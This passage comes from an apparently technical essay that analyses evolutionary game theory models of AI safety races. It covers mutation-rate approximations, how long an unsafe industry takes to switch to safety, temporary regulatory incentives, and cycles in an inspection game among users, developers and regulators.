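A direct calculation supports the smaller number. If payoffs had no influence ($\beta=0$), a hundred developers would all use the same strategy 95 per cent of the time at a mutation rate of 0.0001, but only about 38 per cent at 0.002. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, found that without selection the population is mostly mixed once the mutation rate exceeds $1/(Z+2)$, which is about 0.01 for a hundred developers.

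That boundary depends on population size, so a mutation rate low enough for the approximation to hold in a small industry can be too high in a large one. In a prisoner's dilemma that Traulsen and colleagues simulated, a population of 50 most often consisted entirely of defectors. With 10,000 members and the same mutation rate, the most common state had about 14 per cent cooperators, because in a large population someone is always trying a strategy at random.

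The approximation works at higher mutation rates when selection is strong, as it is in the fast race. At a setback probability of 0.6 and $\beta=0.1$, a safe newcomer among unsafe developers earns about 29 less than they do and soon switches to unsafe development, so the industry is uniform about 90 per cent of the time even at a mutation rate of 0.002. At a rate of 0.05 it is seldom exactly uniform, but on average about 97 per cent of developers are still unsafe. The approximation gives practically 100 per cent, a difference that would hardly matter to a regulator.

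### Whether the slow race keeps its mixture

The slow race is a coexistence game, but the approximation holds at mutation rates far above the bound of $4\times10^{-45}$, because the payoffs that maintain the mixture of strategies are so small.

In a finite population the balance point is 84 safe developers out of 100. To become uniformly safe, the population has to lose its last 16 unsafe developers even though unsafe development pays slightly more throughout that range, by at most 0.09 a round. At $\beta=0.1$, a developer copies a rival who earns 0.09 more with probability only 0.502. Selection is therefore too weak to keep the population near the balance point, and random copying eventually eliminates one of the strategies.

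The table shows what the model's payoffs and copying rule imply for this race at three selection strengths, with a setback probability of 0.1. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted the mutation rate of 0.05 to the behaviour of people playing a race game.

| Selection strength | Average share safe, rare mutation | Average share safe, mutation rate 0.05 | Mutation rate at which the industry is uniform 95% of the time |
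|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 54% | 0.00009 |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 68% | 0.00008 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 81% | 0.000001 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the approximation needs a mutation rate below about 0.00009. This threshold is nearly the same as for copying by pure chance, and about forty orders of magnitude above Wu and colleagues' general bound for coexistence games. Their bound assumes that selection strength stays fixed while the population grows, but they note that if $Z\beta$ is of order 1, then $1/(Z\ln Z)$ is the right scale for every game. In the slow race $Z\beta$ is 10, but the payoff differences it multiplies are mostly well below a half.

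At $\beta=0.1$, the average of 86 per cent safe is the share of time the industry spends all safe, while the 83 per cent in the stable mixture is the share of developers who are safe, so the two figures are close only by coincidence. A regulator would prepare very differently for an industry that is occasionally all unsafe than for one in which about a sixth of developers are unsafe at any given time.

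At $\beta=1$ the industry still drifts easily from the mixture to full safety, since only a few developers have to change and selection against the change is weak. It almost never reaches the state where all developers are unsafe, because the odds between the two uniform states are about 70 million to one in favour of safety. The mixture becomes hard to leave only at around $\beta=10$, where a developer has a 0.7 probability of copying a rival that earns 0.09 more. At that value, the approximation fails unless experiments are rarer than about one in a million revisions.

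It is hard to say whether 10 is a plausible selection strength for a slow race. The imitation rule depends on absolute differences in payoff. With $\beta$ at 0.1, developers almost always copy a more successful rival in the fast race, where payoffs differ by tens of units, but are nearly indifferent in the slow race, where payoffs differ by tenths of a unit. Yet an unsafe developer among safe ones in the slow race earns about 9 per cent more than they do, which real companies would probably notice. Han and colleagues use one value of $\beta$ for both races when they compare them, which assumes that developers care less about the same percentage advantage when payoffs are small. If $\beta$ is higher in the slow race, the mixture deserves to be taken seriously.

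### Which strategy leads at any mutation rate

The table also shows how far the safe share can fall below the prediction when experiments are common. At $\beta=1$, the approximation predicts almost no unsafe development, but about a third of developers are unsafe at a mutation rate of 0.05. The safe share still stays above a half in every case, and there is a general reason for this.

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that for a wide class of processes, the more common of two strategies is the same at every mutation rate and every selection strength above zero. In the notation of the race, safe developers are on average the majority exactly when

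$$(Z-2)\,a_{SS}+Z\,a_{SU}>Z\,a_{US}+(Z-2)\,a_{UU}.$$

For a large population this is risk dominance, and the small correction arises because no developer races against itself.

The proof uses symmetry. If the two sides are equal, safe developers have the same advantage when there are 30 of them as unsafe developers have when there are 30 of them. The population therefore spends as much time with 30 safe developers as with 70, and the average share of safe developers is one half. Raising either of the safe developers' payoffs increases that share, and raising either of the unsafe developers' payoffs reduces it. None of these steps depends on how often developers experiment.

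For the fast race with a hundred developers, the condition puts the boundary at a setback probability of 0.771, compared with 0.768 under plain risk dominance. The upper edge of the dilemma zone therefore stays almost the same even when developers experiment frequently. The theorem does not determine the size of the majority, which could be 54 per cent or 99 per cent.

The result of Antal and colleagues depends on two conditions, though, which the race models do not always meet. A player's total payoff must be the sum of its payoffs from separate pairwise encounters, and strategies must spread according to payoff differences alone. The Fermi rule meets the second condition, but the standard Moran process, a biological model in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, meets it only when selection is weak.

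The first condition fails when more than two developers enter the same race, because one unsafe rival is then enough to cost a safe developer the prize, and a second adds little further harm. With $N$ developers in each race, the upper boundary in the 2020 model is $1-1/(NH_Ns)$, which assumes rare mutation. At the opposite extreme, experimentation is so frequent that half of a large population is always safe and half unsafe. Comparing average payoffs in that population, and again ignoring the small terms, gives

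$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{(2^N-1)\,s}.$$

With two developers, both formulas contain the factor 3, so they agree, as the theorem requires. With five developers and a speed advantage of 1.5, the boundary moves from 0.94 to 0.98. Frequent experimentation makes the dilemma zone larger in races with many developers, although the zone already covered most of the range with the boundary at 0.94.

A third condition is that developers are equally likely to experiment in either direction. This is doubtful for safety, because a company can drop a test in an afternoon but may need months to build one. Fudenberg and Imhof stress that unequal mutation rates change the long-run shares even when all the rates are tiny. In one of their examples, with three strategies and ten players, making the users of one strategy a hundred times less likely to experiment raised its share from 6 to 87 per cent. With fifty players,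 the same change left its share below 1 per cent.

Unequal rates of experimentation likewise matter much more in the slow race than in the fast one. In the slow race at $\beta=0.1$, the odds in favour of safety under rare mutation are only about six to one. If safe developers try cutting corners ten times as often as unsafe developers try precautions, the industry is safe 38 per cent of the time instead of 86 per cent, and unsafe development becomes the leading strategy. In the fast race the same imbalance moves the boundary by only 0.002 in setback probability, because selection is so much stronger. New behaviour can also come from mistakes. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, mention people who misjudge how well somebody else is doing or who copy a strategy wrongly, and there is no reason to expect such errors to be evenly balanced.

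Recent work still relies on the approximation. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) uses it for a model of rewards and penalties and describes it as valid well beyond the limit of very rare mutation. That is fair for games like the fast race. For a coexistence game, it depends on how one interprets the result. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* suggests describing a population by its most frequent strategy, which makes sense at any mutation rate. In the slow race at $\beta=1$ and a mutation rate of 0.05, safe developers are the majority for well over nine-tenths of the time, so a prediction of "mostly safe" would be correct in this sense. At $\beta=0.1$ they are the majority for only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 86 per cent that the approximation predicts.

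The results above are for two strategies. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) found in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* that, with three or more strategies and weak selection, the condition that determines which strategies do well at low mutation rates differs from the one at high rates.

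## How long a switch from unsafe to safe takes

Risk dominance determines which strategy leads over the very long run, but a regulator also needs to know how long that run is. In the compliance zone of a fast race, Han and colleagues expect a rule against unsafe development to have no effect, because developers will end up safe anyway. Yet for most of that zone, from a setback probability of about 0.77 to 0.98, the race is a coordination game, so an industry in which every developer cuts corners is also stable. If the industry starts unsafe and developers copy one another, it may stay unsafe for longer than any government lasts.

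### Why one safe developer rarely starts a trend

Take the example race with a hundred developers, a selection strength of 0.1 and a setback probability of 0.8. If $k$ developers are safe, the average payoff of a safe developer exceeds that of an unsafe one by

$$P_S(k)-P_U(k)=\frac{34.26\,k-1385.7}{99}.$$

This is negative until $k$ reaches 41. The first developer to take precautions earns 1.8 a round while the others average about 15.5, so it will probably go back to cutting corners long before forty others join it. Its chance of converting the whole industry is about $8\times10^{-14}$, or 1 in 13 trillion. If developers copied one another at random, the chance would be 1 in 100.

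The model's long-run forecast for this same race is that developers are safe practically all the time. Both results are correct, because the stationary distribution depends only on the ratio between the chance that a lone safe developer converts an unsafe industry and the chance that a lone unsafe developer converts a safe one. Both events practically never happen, but the first is 160 trillion times as likely as the second, which has a chance of about $5\times10^{-28}$.

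| Developers | Setback probability | Safe developers needed before copying favours safety | Chance that one safe newcomer converts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 41 | 1 in 13 trillion |
| 100 | 0.9 | 16 | 1 in 1,060 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 in 186 |

In a very large population, the thresholds for setback probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 are 39 and 14 per cent. The threshold share changes little with the number of developers, but the chance of reaching it changes enormously. Between ten and a hundred developers, every ten added make a safe newcomer's success about sixteen times less likely. (With only ten developers, the long-run odds between safe and unsafe are also nearly even, so the forecast itself is weaker.)

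Developers who pay closer attention to payoffs are less likely to switch from unsafe to safe. Raising the selection strength from 0.1 to 1 cuts a safe newcomer's chance of taking over a group of a hundred developers to around $10^{-120}$, because each developer is then nearly certain to notice that the newcomer earns less.

### From probabilities to years

How long the industry takes to switch from unsafe to safe depends on how often a developer tries safety. Under the rare-mutation approximation, the industry switches at a rate of $\frac{\mu}{2}\rho_{U\to S}$ per step, so the average wait is $2/(\mu\rho_{U\to S})$ steps. One developer revises its strategy at each step, so in an industry of a hundred developers, each revises once every hundred steps on average.

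The approximation estimates this wait well at a mutation rate of 0.0001. At 0.05 it can be wrong by a factor of millions, because a developer that tries safety usually does so while several others are trying it too. The second column of waits therefore comes from tracking the number of safe developers step by step. "Mostly safe" means 50 safe developers in a population of 100, or eight in a population of ten.

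| Developers | Setback probability | Revisions per developer until mostly safe, mutation rate 0.0001 | The same, mutation rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | over 2 quadrillion | about 700,000 |
| 100 | 0.9 | about 200,000 | about 18 |
| 10 | 0.8 | about 360,000 | about 270 |

If each developer reconsiders its approach once a month, 700,000 revisions take nearly 60,000 years, 270 take about 22 years, and 18 take a year and a half. The advice not to intervene in the compliance zone is therefore sound in only one part of it, where the setback probability is 0.9 and developers experiment often. Enough developers are then trying safety at any given time for the industry to drift past the threshold of 16. At a setback probability of 0.8, the threshold is too far away for this to happen, even if one revision in twenty is a random trial.

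Economists encountered this problem in the early 1990s. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studied a finite population whose members move towards whatever currently succeeds but occasionally make mistakes. In a coordination game with two stable states, a population that made no mistakes would settle in one of them, depending on where it started. Mistakes sometimes move the population from one state to the other, and as they become rarer, it spends nearly all its time in the state that is harder to leave.

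Weidenholzer's (2010) survey of the research that followed, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains the result by counting mistakes. Suppose there are 101 players, and the risk-dominant strategy is the better choice once two-fifths of the others use it. It then takes 40 mistakes to move everybody to that strategy and 60 to move everybody away, so the population ends up using it most of the time. But the expected wait for the switch to that strategy grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-40}$ as the probability of a mistake, $\varepsilon$, shrinks. The fast race at a setback probability of 0.8 has almost the same threshold. If a hundred developers each chose the strategy with the higher payoff but made a mistake one time in twenty, the chance of 40 mistakes in the same period would be about $6\times10^{-26}$.

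Mailath and colleagues were aware of the difficulty. Weidenholzer repeats their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people regard as inefficient. QWERTY has so many users that individuals switching independently would not replace it within any reasonable time.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) makes the same distinction in a model of AI audits. Users choose between an AI agent that seeks their approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. They compare experiences and copy one another under the Fermi rule, as developers do in the race models. The paper separates whether imitation favours the audited agent from whether users will adopt it in time. Timing matters because every request draws on a resource pool that does not refill.

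Both answers can be yes only if the number of users, $N_c$, lies between two limits. If the audited agent spreads once a share $X^*$ of users have adopted it, the lower limit is $2/(1-2X^*)$. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the community needs more than ten users for imitation to favour the audited agent. The upper limit exists because imitation works against the first adopters, and overcoming this takes longer when there are more users. The upper limit is higher if copying is more random or if users try the audited agent unprompted more often. But it rises only with the logarithm of the resources, so even a huge increase in resources raises it by only a few users.

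$N_c$ counts independent sources of experience, so it is small for a large community whose members all repeat the same few stories. Lewis-Sandy's model is about users, does not include a race and is not fitted to data, so it cannot give a waiting time for AI developers. It does show that, even without the race payoffs, an outcome can be favoured but not reached in time.

### Races between neighbours

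All these waiting times come from models in which every developer is equally likely to race every other. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) showed that history largely determines behaviour in a large population where anyone can meet anyone, but that the long-run forecast can become relevant much sooner when players interact with only a few neighbours.

Weidenholzer explains the mechanism using a circle of $N$ players, each interacting with the $k$ nearest on either side. A risk-dominant strategy is by definition the better choice when half of a player's neighbours use it. A group of $k$ adjacent users is therefore enough to make the players at its edges switch, then the players next to them, and so on around the circle. The expected wait for this switch grows like $\varepsilon^{-k}$, whatever the circle's size. Leaving the risk-dominant strategy still takes at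 least about $N/(k+1)$ mistakes, because any surviving group of $k+1$ adjacent users will spread again.

Ellison's players choose their best reply, but a similar effect appears in the fast race when developers copy one another. Suppose a hundred developers form a ring, each races only its two neighbours, and the setback probability is 0.8. The first safe developer still earns less than its neighbours, 1.8 a round against 22.8. But once two adjacent developers are safe, each earns 26.4, because one of its two races is against a safe rival. The unsafe developers beside them still earn 22.8, so copying now favours safety at both edges of the group. A single safe developer converts the whole ring with a probability of about 1 in 28, compared with 1 in 13 trillion when everybody races everybody.

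Local racing speeds up whichever change risk dominance favours, including a change from safe to unsafe development. At a setback probability of 0.7, for example, unsafe development is risk-dominant. One unsafe newcomer among a hundred safe developers then has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of taking over if the industry is well-mixed, but a 78 per cent chance on the ring.

AI developers probably do not resemble a ring. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) describes a result by the economist Stephen Morris for players on an infinite network who always choose the best reply to their neighbours. A strategy can spread from a small group to everyone if the number of players within a given distance grows slowly as that distance increases, as it does along a line. Companies that sell to the same worldwide market are all one step apart, so the waiting times in the well-mixed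 model are more relevant to them. Developers of specialised products, however, might race in smaller, partly overlapping groups.

### When mistakes depend on the situation

Long-run forecasts also depend on how mistakes are modelled. Mailath and colleagues assumed that everybody errs equally often whatever the population is doing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, dropped that assumption and proved that, for any state where the population can settle, there are arbitrarily small error rates under which it spends nearly all its time there. Without an assumption about how error rates vary, the model therefore can't single out one of these states as the long-run outcome.

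Bergin and Lipman's example is a coordination game in which two players earn 8 each if both choose strategy 1 and 6 each if both choose strategy 2. If their choices differ, the player with strategy 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. Strategy 2 is risk-dominant, so with equal mutation rates a large population ends up playing it, although everybody would earn more if all played strategy 1. But people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. Bergin and Lipman let the mutation rate be $\varepsilon$ where strategy 2 prevails and $\varepsilon^a$ where strategy 1 does. If $a$ is greater than about 1.5, the population settles on strategy 1 instead.

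For this to happen, the two rates must shrink at different speeds. A constant tenfold difference between them would not change which resting place prevails in the limit. At any actual mutation rate, though, a modest difference can be enough. In the race with a setback probability of 0.8, leaving the unsafe state takes about 40 simultaneous mistakes and leaving the safe state takes about 60. Suppose developers otherwise always choose the better-paying strategy. If they make a mistake once in 20 revisions in a safe industry but less than about once in 90 in an unsafe one, the long-run forecast changes from safe to unsafe.

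An unsafe industry could plausibly experiment either more or less than a safe one. Safe developers in this race earn 51 a round and unsafe ones 15.3, so by Bergin and Lipman's reasoning the unsafe industry should experiment more, which favours safety. But after years without an accident, a safe industry might try dropping precautions. Bergin and Lipman also cite work by the economist Lawrence Blume in which people experiment less in a situation the more often they have been in it. In that case, the longer an industry had been unsafe, the less likely it would be to try anything else.

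Several economists replied by asking which mistakes people would actually make. In *Evolution with Mutations Driven by Control Costs*, van Damme and Weibull (1998) assumed that players can make mistakes less likely, but only at a cost. The risk-dominant strategy then wins again in coordination games with two strategies. They developed the argument further in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (2000).

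In the race model, at a setback probability of 0.8, a developer who slips into unsafe work in a safe industry loses 20.8 a round, while one who slips into safe work in an unsafe industry loses 13.5. Developers will take more care to avoid the larger loss, so the safe state becomes even harder to leave. At 0.7 the losses are 5.6 and 21.2, so the unsafe state becomes harder to leave instead. A strategy is risk-dominant in a coordination game exactly when a player loses more by abandoning it by mistake than by abandoning the other, so this kind of care always reinforces the original forecast.

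Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that the result comes from the assumption that players consider their payoff losses when they decide how careful to be, not from the cost of control. That assumption is reasonable for slips but less convincing for deliberate experiments, which a company may make because it is dissatisfied with what everybody earns, itself included.

Weidenholzer reports another reply, by In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Ákos Valentinyi, that does not require a theory of mistakes. On a large enough circle, a few mistakes are enough to start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy, but the number needed to undo it grows with the size of the circle, so moderate differences in mistake rates cannot offset the gap. This supports the forecast only where developers race just their neighbours. If every developer races every other, the forecast still depends on how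 mistake rates vary with circumstances, and there are no data on this for AI developers.

### When a temporary push is enough

If an industry can stay unsafe for thousands of years in a zone where safety is "selected", then "no regulation needed" is poor advice for an industry that starts out unsafe. At a setback probability of 0.8, its developers would average a payoff of 15.3 a round until they switched, instead of the 51 they would get by being safe. Han and colleagues acknowledge that encouraging developers to adopt safety faster in the compliance zone "can potentially be useful", mainly where developers are still exploring. The long waiting times are a much stronger reason to encourage them.

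An advantage of a coordination game is that the regulator can end its support once enough developers have switched to safety. The table shows the bonus per round that a safe developer would need for safety to be worthwhile when all its rivals are unsafe, and when all of them are safe. A fine of the same expected size on unsafe developers would have the same effect on whether safety is worthwhile.

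| Setback probability | Bonus needed when all rivals are unsafe | Bonus needed when all rivals are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 28.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 21.2 | none |
| 0.8 | 13.5 | none |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | none |

At 0.6 the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so the incentive can shrink but must continue indefinitely. Without it, a single unsafe developer would probably lead the rest of a safe industry to become unsafe too. From 0.7 upwards the last column is empty, and a subsidy, a joint pledge or a rule with an expiry date could in principle have a lasting effect.

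The support has to reach enough developers at about the same time. Persuading them one at a time wastes most of the effort if each is free to give up before the next joins. Suppose the setback probability is 0.8 and the hundred developers only copy one another once the support ends. If 30 are safe at that point, the whole industry becomes safe with a probability of 3 per cent. The probability is 47 per cent if 40 are safe and 96 per cent if 50 are.

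How long the industry stays safe depends on where the race lies in the coordination range. At 0.8, an industry that has become safe stays mostly safe even with a mutation rate of 0.05. At 0.7, the push must make at least 80 developers safe, and stopping at 90 gives a 95 per cent chance of success if nobody experiments. But with a mutation rate of 0.05, random trials alone would take the industry back below the threshold, and most developers would be unsafe again after roughly 25 revisions each. A temporary push is therefore a reasonable plan in the compliance zone, but it is risky in the part of the dilemma zone that is also a coordination game, from 0.66 to about 0.77, because there it depends on developers rarely experimenting.

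A regulator will seldom know whether the setback probability is 0.6 or 0.8, but it could withdraw the incentive in stages and watch whether developers return to cutting corners. If they relapse while nearly all their rivals are still acting safely, the incentive has to continue. This test is suitable only where a relapse would do little harm, and it would be reckless for a technology whose failures harm people outside the industry.

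A lasting push also preserves the standard it establishes, even a bad one. In Lewis-Sandy's model, an audited agent whose idea of harm differs from the community's can become dominant just as a good one can, if users find it useful enough. Once everybody has adopted it, imitation can't reverse the change, and correcting it would take some force from outside the model. The same would apply to a safety rule that developers had agreed on in a hurry. If it covered the wrong risks, the first developer to follow a better rule could be as unlikely to succeed as the first safe developer in an unsafe industry.

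## Cycles and mixtures with several strategies or populations

The guarantee that one strategy leads at every mutation rate holds for two strategies in a single population, but AI race models often have more strategies or populations. The 2020 model has three strategies once it includes conditionally safe developers, and Alalawi and colleagues study three populations that respond to one another. With a third strategy, the leader can depend on how often developers experiment. With several populations, behaviour can cycle, and the rare-mutation approximation can then mislead a regulator about how much enforcement to expect and which incentives would improve safety.

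### A third strategy can change the ranking

For a game with $n$ strategies, write $a_{ij}$ for the payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. Antal and colleagues proved that under weak selection, where payoffs barely influence copying, strategy $k$ has more than an equal share of a large population on average when

$$L_k+Z\mu H_k>0,$$

$$L_k=\frac1n\sum_i(a_{kk}+a_{ki}-a_{ik}-a_{ii}),\qquad H_k=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(a_{kj}-a_{ij}).$$

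The strategy with the highest value of $L_k+Z\mu H_k$ is the most common. $L_k$ adds up the risk-dominance comparisons between $k$ and each other strategy, because when experimentation is rare, only two strategies compete at a time. $H_k$ compares payoffs in a population where all strategies are equally common, which is roughly what frequent experimentation produces. With two strategies, $H_k$ is always half of $L_k$, so the mutation rate cannot change the sign of the total. With three, $L_k$ and $H_k$ can have opposite signs.

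One example from Antal and colleagues starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator would. Two cooperators earn 10 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. They then add "loners", who stay out of the game, so that everybody earns 0 in an encounter with one. Cooperators are now the most common type if mutations are rare, because they have a much larger advantage over loners than defectors do. Once $Z\mu$ exceeds 2, which is a mutation rate of 0.02 in a population of 100, defectors become the most common type.

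By the same formula, the most common strategy in the fast race with safe, unsafe and conditionally safe developers depends on the mutation rate. At a setback probability of 0.75, unsafe development is the most common strategy if mutations are rare. In a population of 100, both of the other strategies overtake it once the mutation rate passes about 0.015. Two out of three mutations produce a developer that starts out safe, so when mutations are frequent, safe developers meet safe rivals more often. The setback probability at which unsafe development loses its lead falls from 0.77 with rare mutations to 0.73 with frequent ones.

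This shift narrows the dilemma zone slightly. The formula behind it assumes weak selection, which in the fast race would require $\beta$ to be well below 0.0001, since payoffs differ by tens of units. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula does not give the mutation rate at which the lead changes. Antal and colleagues argue that the condition on $H_k$ holds at any selection strength if nearly every revision is a random trial, but then all three strategies are almost equally common.

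### When experiments help conditional strategies

Mutation can have a much larger effect on strategies that respond to what a rival did before. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated a repeated game where cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player a benefit $b$. Each player has one probability of cooperating after the other cooperated and another after the other defected. When mutation was rare, there was little cooperation if $c$ was more than half of $b$. In a population of 100, mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03 produced high levels of cooperation even at those costs.

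To find out why, they reduced the game to three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and "generous tit-for-tat", which cooperates after cooperation and occasionally forgives a defection. When mutations are rare, the population cycles. Generous players sometimes replace defectors. With no defectors left, generous players and unconditional cooperators earn the same, so the population drifts between them by chance. Once enough players cooperate unconditionally, defectors can invade again. With a cost of 0.7 and a benefit of 1, almost everyone defects at mutation rates below about 0.004, while cooperation reaches about 90 per cent at rates between 0.025 and 0.06.

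Mutations help cooperation in two ways. Several generous players can appear at once, so they more easily reach the number at which generosity is advantageous. The steady appearance of defectors also gives generous players a small advantage over unconditional cooperators, which stops the population from drifting toward unconditional cooperation. Tkadlec and colleagues confirmed that this drift matters by replacing unconditional cooperators with a second copy of the defectors. Cooperation then stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

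Conditionally safe developers resemble these reciprocators, but they do not get the same benefit in the fast race. There they do slightly worse than always-safe developers against an unsafe rival, so the presence of a few unsafe developers gives them no advantage.

A slow race without detection is more promising. At a setback probability of 0.55, an unsafe developer earns 1.08 a round against a safe one, two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 0.9 each. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer earns 0.6 and a conditionally safe one earns about 0.9, if its own risk of a setback is included. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which experiments can protect reciprocators. But it arises only at setback probabilities between 0.5 and about 0.58, and only if developers notice payoff differences of a few tenths. Tkadlec and colleagues mostly used a selection strength of 10.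 At a strength of 0.1, random copying would obscure most of the effect.

### Users, developers and regulators

Alalawi and colleagues model encounters between one user, one developer and one regulator, each drawn at random from its own population. The user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI product, the developer whether to make it safe, and the regulator whether to enforce the rules.

A safe product gives its user a benefit $b_U$, and an unsafe one gives $\varepsilon b_U$, where $\varepsilon$ is negative if the unsafe product does more harm than good. Making a product safe costs the developer $c_P$, and an enforcing regulator imposes a fine $u$ on an unsafe developer. Enforcement costs the regulator $c_R$, plus $v$ for each punishment. Regulators receive funding $b_R$ when users adopt the product.

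Regulators neglect enforcement in this basic version, so users either adopt unsafe products that still benefit them or adopt nothing. Alalawi and colleagues therefore consider a reward $b_{fo}$ for each unsafe developer a regulator catches. The table gives the payoffs when the user trusts, with $b_U=b_P=b_R=4$, $c_P=c_R=v=0.5$, $u=1.5$ and $b_{fo}=2$. Here $b_P$ is the developer's income from a sale.

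| Developer and regulator | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, enforcing | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe, idle | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe, enforcing | $4\varepsilon$ | 2.5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, idle | $4\varepsilon$ | 4 | 4 |

No combination in the table is stable if users always trust. Developers do better by being safe when regulators enforce, but once developers are safe, regulators save money by doing nothing. Developers then drop their precautions, which makes enforcement profitable again. Economists call this an inspection game, and it has the same structure as a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match.

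Alalawi and colleagues also consider users who adopt a product only if the regulator has a good reputation, so an idle regulator loses its funding. They found that such users could bring about safe products and effective enforcement if the cost of enforcement, $c_R$, was 0.5, but not if it was 5, which is more than the funding of 4 that enforcement protected. They advise governments to help users judge regulators, build their own capacity to test AI systems, and subsidise promising evaluators.

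### The loops in the inspection game

Let $y$ be the share of safe developers and $z$ the share of enforcing regulators. With every user trusting, the replicator dynamics are

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=y(1-y)(1.5z-0.5),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=z(1-z)(1-1.5y).$$

Both shares stand still when two-thirds of developers are safe and one-third of regulators enforce. From any other mixture, the shares circle around this point. Alalawi and colleagues describe the result as a "stable limit cycle", which means a single loop that attracts nearby paths. The equations give something different. Consider the quantity

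$$Q=y^2(1-y)\,z(1-z)^2.$$

Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ln Q}{dt}=(2-3y)(1.5z-0.5)+(1-3z)(1-1.5y)=0,$$

because the two products are equal and opposite. $Q$ therefore keeps its starting value for ever, and each value of $Q$ corresponds to its own closed loop. If one-third of regulators enforce at the start and half of developers are safe, the safe share swings between 50 and 81 per cent and the enforcing share between 19 and 50 per cent. If only a tenth of developers are safe at the start, the swings run from 10 to 99 per cent and from 1 to 90 per cent. Neither loop draws in the other, and a disturbance leaves the industry on a new loop.

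If some users are distrustful at first but trust then becomes universal, the path settles onto one of the loops, so simulations might suggest a limit cycle. However, the loop depends on the starting point, which matters to a regulator who wants to know how bad the worst phase will be.

The averages are easier to predict than the swings. The quantity $\ln[y/(1-y)]$ changes at the rate $1.5z-0.5$ and returns to its old value after each loop, so $z$ must average exactly one-third over the loop. By the same reasoning, $y$ averages two-thirds. With that average, nearly universal trust survives if $\frac23+\frac13\varepsilon$ is positive, which means that an unsafe product must do less than twice as much harm as a safe one does good. If few users trust at the start, however, regulators may gain too little from enforcement for the loop to begin. Some of the simulations by Alalawi and colleagues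 end this way, with no trust, no enforcement and no safety.

For products that are harmful when unsafe, they also list as stable a state where users trust, developers take precautions and regulators are idle. But a developer in that state gains 0.5 by dropping its precautions and risks no fine, so the state cannot be stable.

### What rare mutation makes of the cycle

The rare-mutation approximation replaces each loop with jumps between four uniform states. All developers are either safe or unsafe, and all regulators either enforce or do not. Only one population changes at a time, so a newcomer's advantage $\Delta$ stays constant while its strategy spreads, and the fixation probability simplifies to

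$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1-e^{-Z\beta\Delta}}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $Z=100$, a regulator that starts enforcing among unsafe developers gains 1, and its strategy takes over with a probability of 9.5 per cent. A developer that becomes safe under enforcement has the same chance. A regulator that goes idle among safe developers, or a developer that becomes unsafe among idle regulators, gains only 0.5, and its strategy takes over with a probability of 4.9 per cent. The industry therefore spends about twice as long in each of the two safe states (33 per cent of its time) as in each of the two unsafe states (17 per cent).

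This makes developers safe 66 per cent of the time, very close to the two-thirds average under replicator dynamics. But regulators enforce 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent under replicator dynamics, so a government that used the approximation to budget for enforcement would expect about one and a half times as much of it. The close match on safety also depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ rises to 10, every advantageous change is almost certain to spread, so the four states last equally long and the safe share falls to 50 per cent.

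### How mutation creates a stable mixture

Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, explain why replicator dynamics with several populations never settle into a mixture. After a suitable rescaling, any cluster of nearby starting mixtures keeps its area as it moves, so its points cannot all converge on one mixture. Only strict Nash equilibria attract the states around them. At such an equilibrium, everyone in a population plays the same strategy, and anyone who deviates earns less.

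Bauer and colleagues then add steady mutation to the equation for each strategy $h$:

$$\frac{dx_h}{dt}=x_h(f_h-\bar f)+M(c_h-x_h).$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average payoff in the population, $M$ is the strength of mutation, and $c_h$ is the share of random trials that produce strategy $h$. The extra term pulls the population towards the mixture that random trials alone would create and makes the cluster shrink. Their example is matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Any amount of mutation turns the centre of the game's loops into an attracting state. Mutation cannot stabilise every mixture. In a coordination game, for example, the balance point between the two strategies still repels.

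For the inspection game, if random trials are equally likely to produce either strategy, a short calculation rules out closed loops whenever $M$ is above zero, and every starting point then leads to the same mixture. With $M=0.01$, small loops shrink by about a fifth each time round, and the mixture is close to two-thirds safe and one-third enforcing. With $M=0.001$, they shrink by only about 2 per cent, so someone watching a few loops could not tell the decline from a permanent cycle. Bauer and colleagues give the same warning about fluctuations in animal populations.

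The outcome depends on how frequent experiments are relative to how strongly payoffs drive copying. Under the Fermi rule, $M$ is roughly $2\mu/\beta$ when payoff differences are small. The table compares the rare-mutation result for 100 developers and 100 regulators with the mixture that a large population would reach at a mutation rate of 0.05, as in the race experiment.

| Selection strength | Rare mutation: safe, enforcing | Mutation rate 0.05: safe, enforcing |
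|---|---|---|
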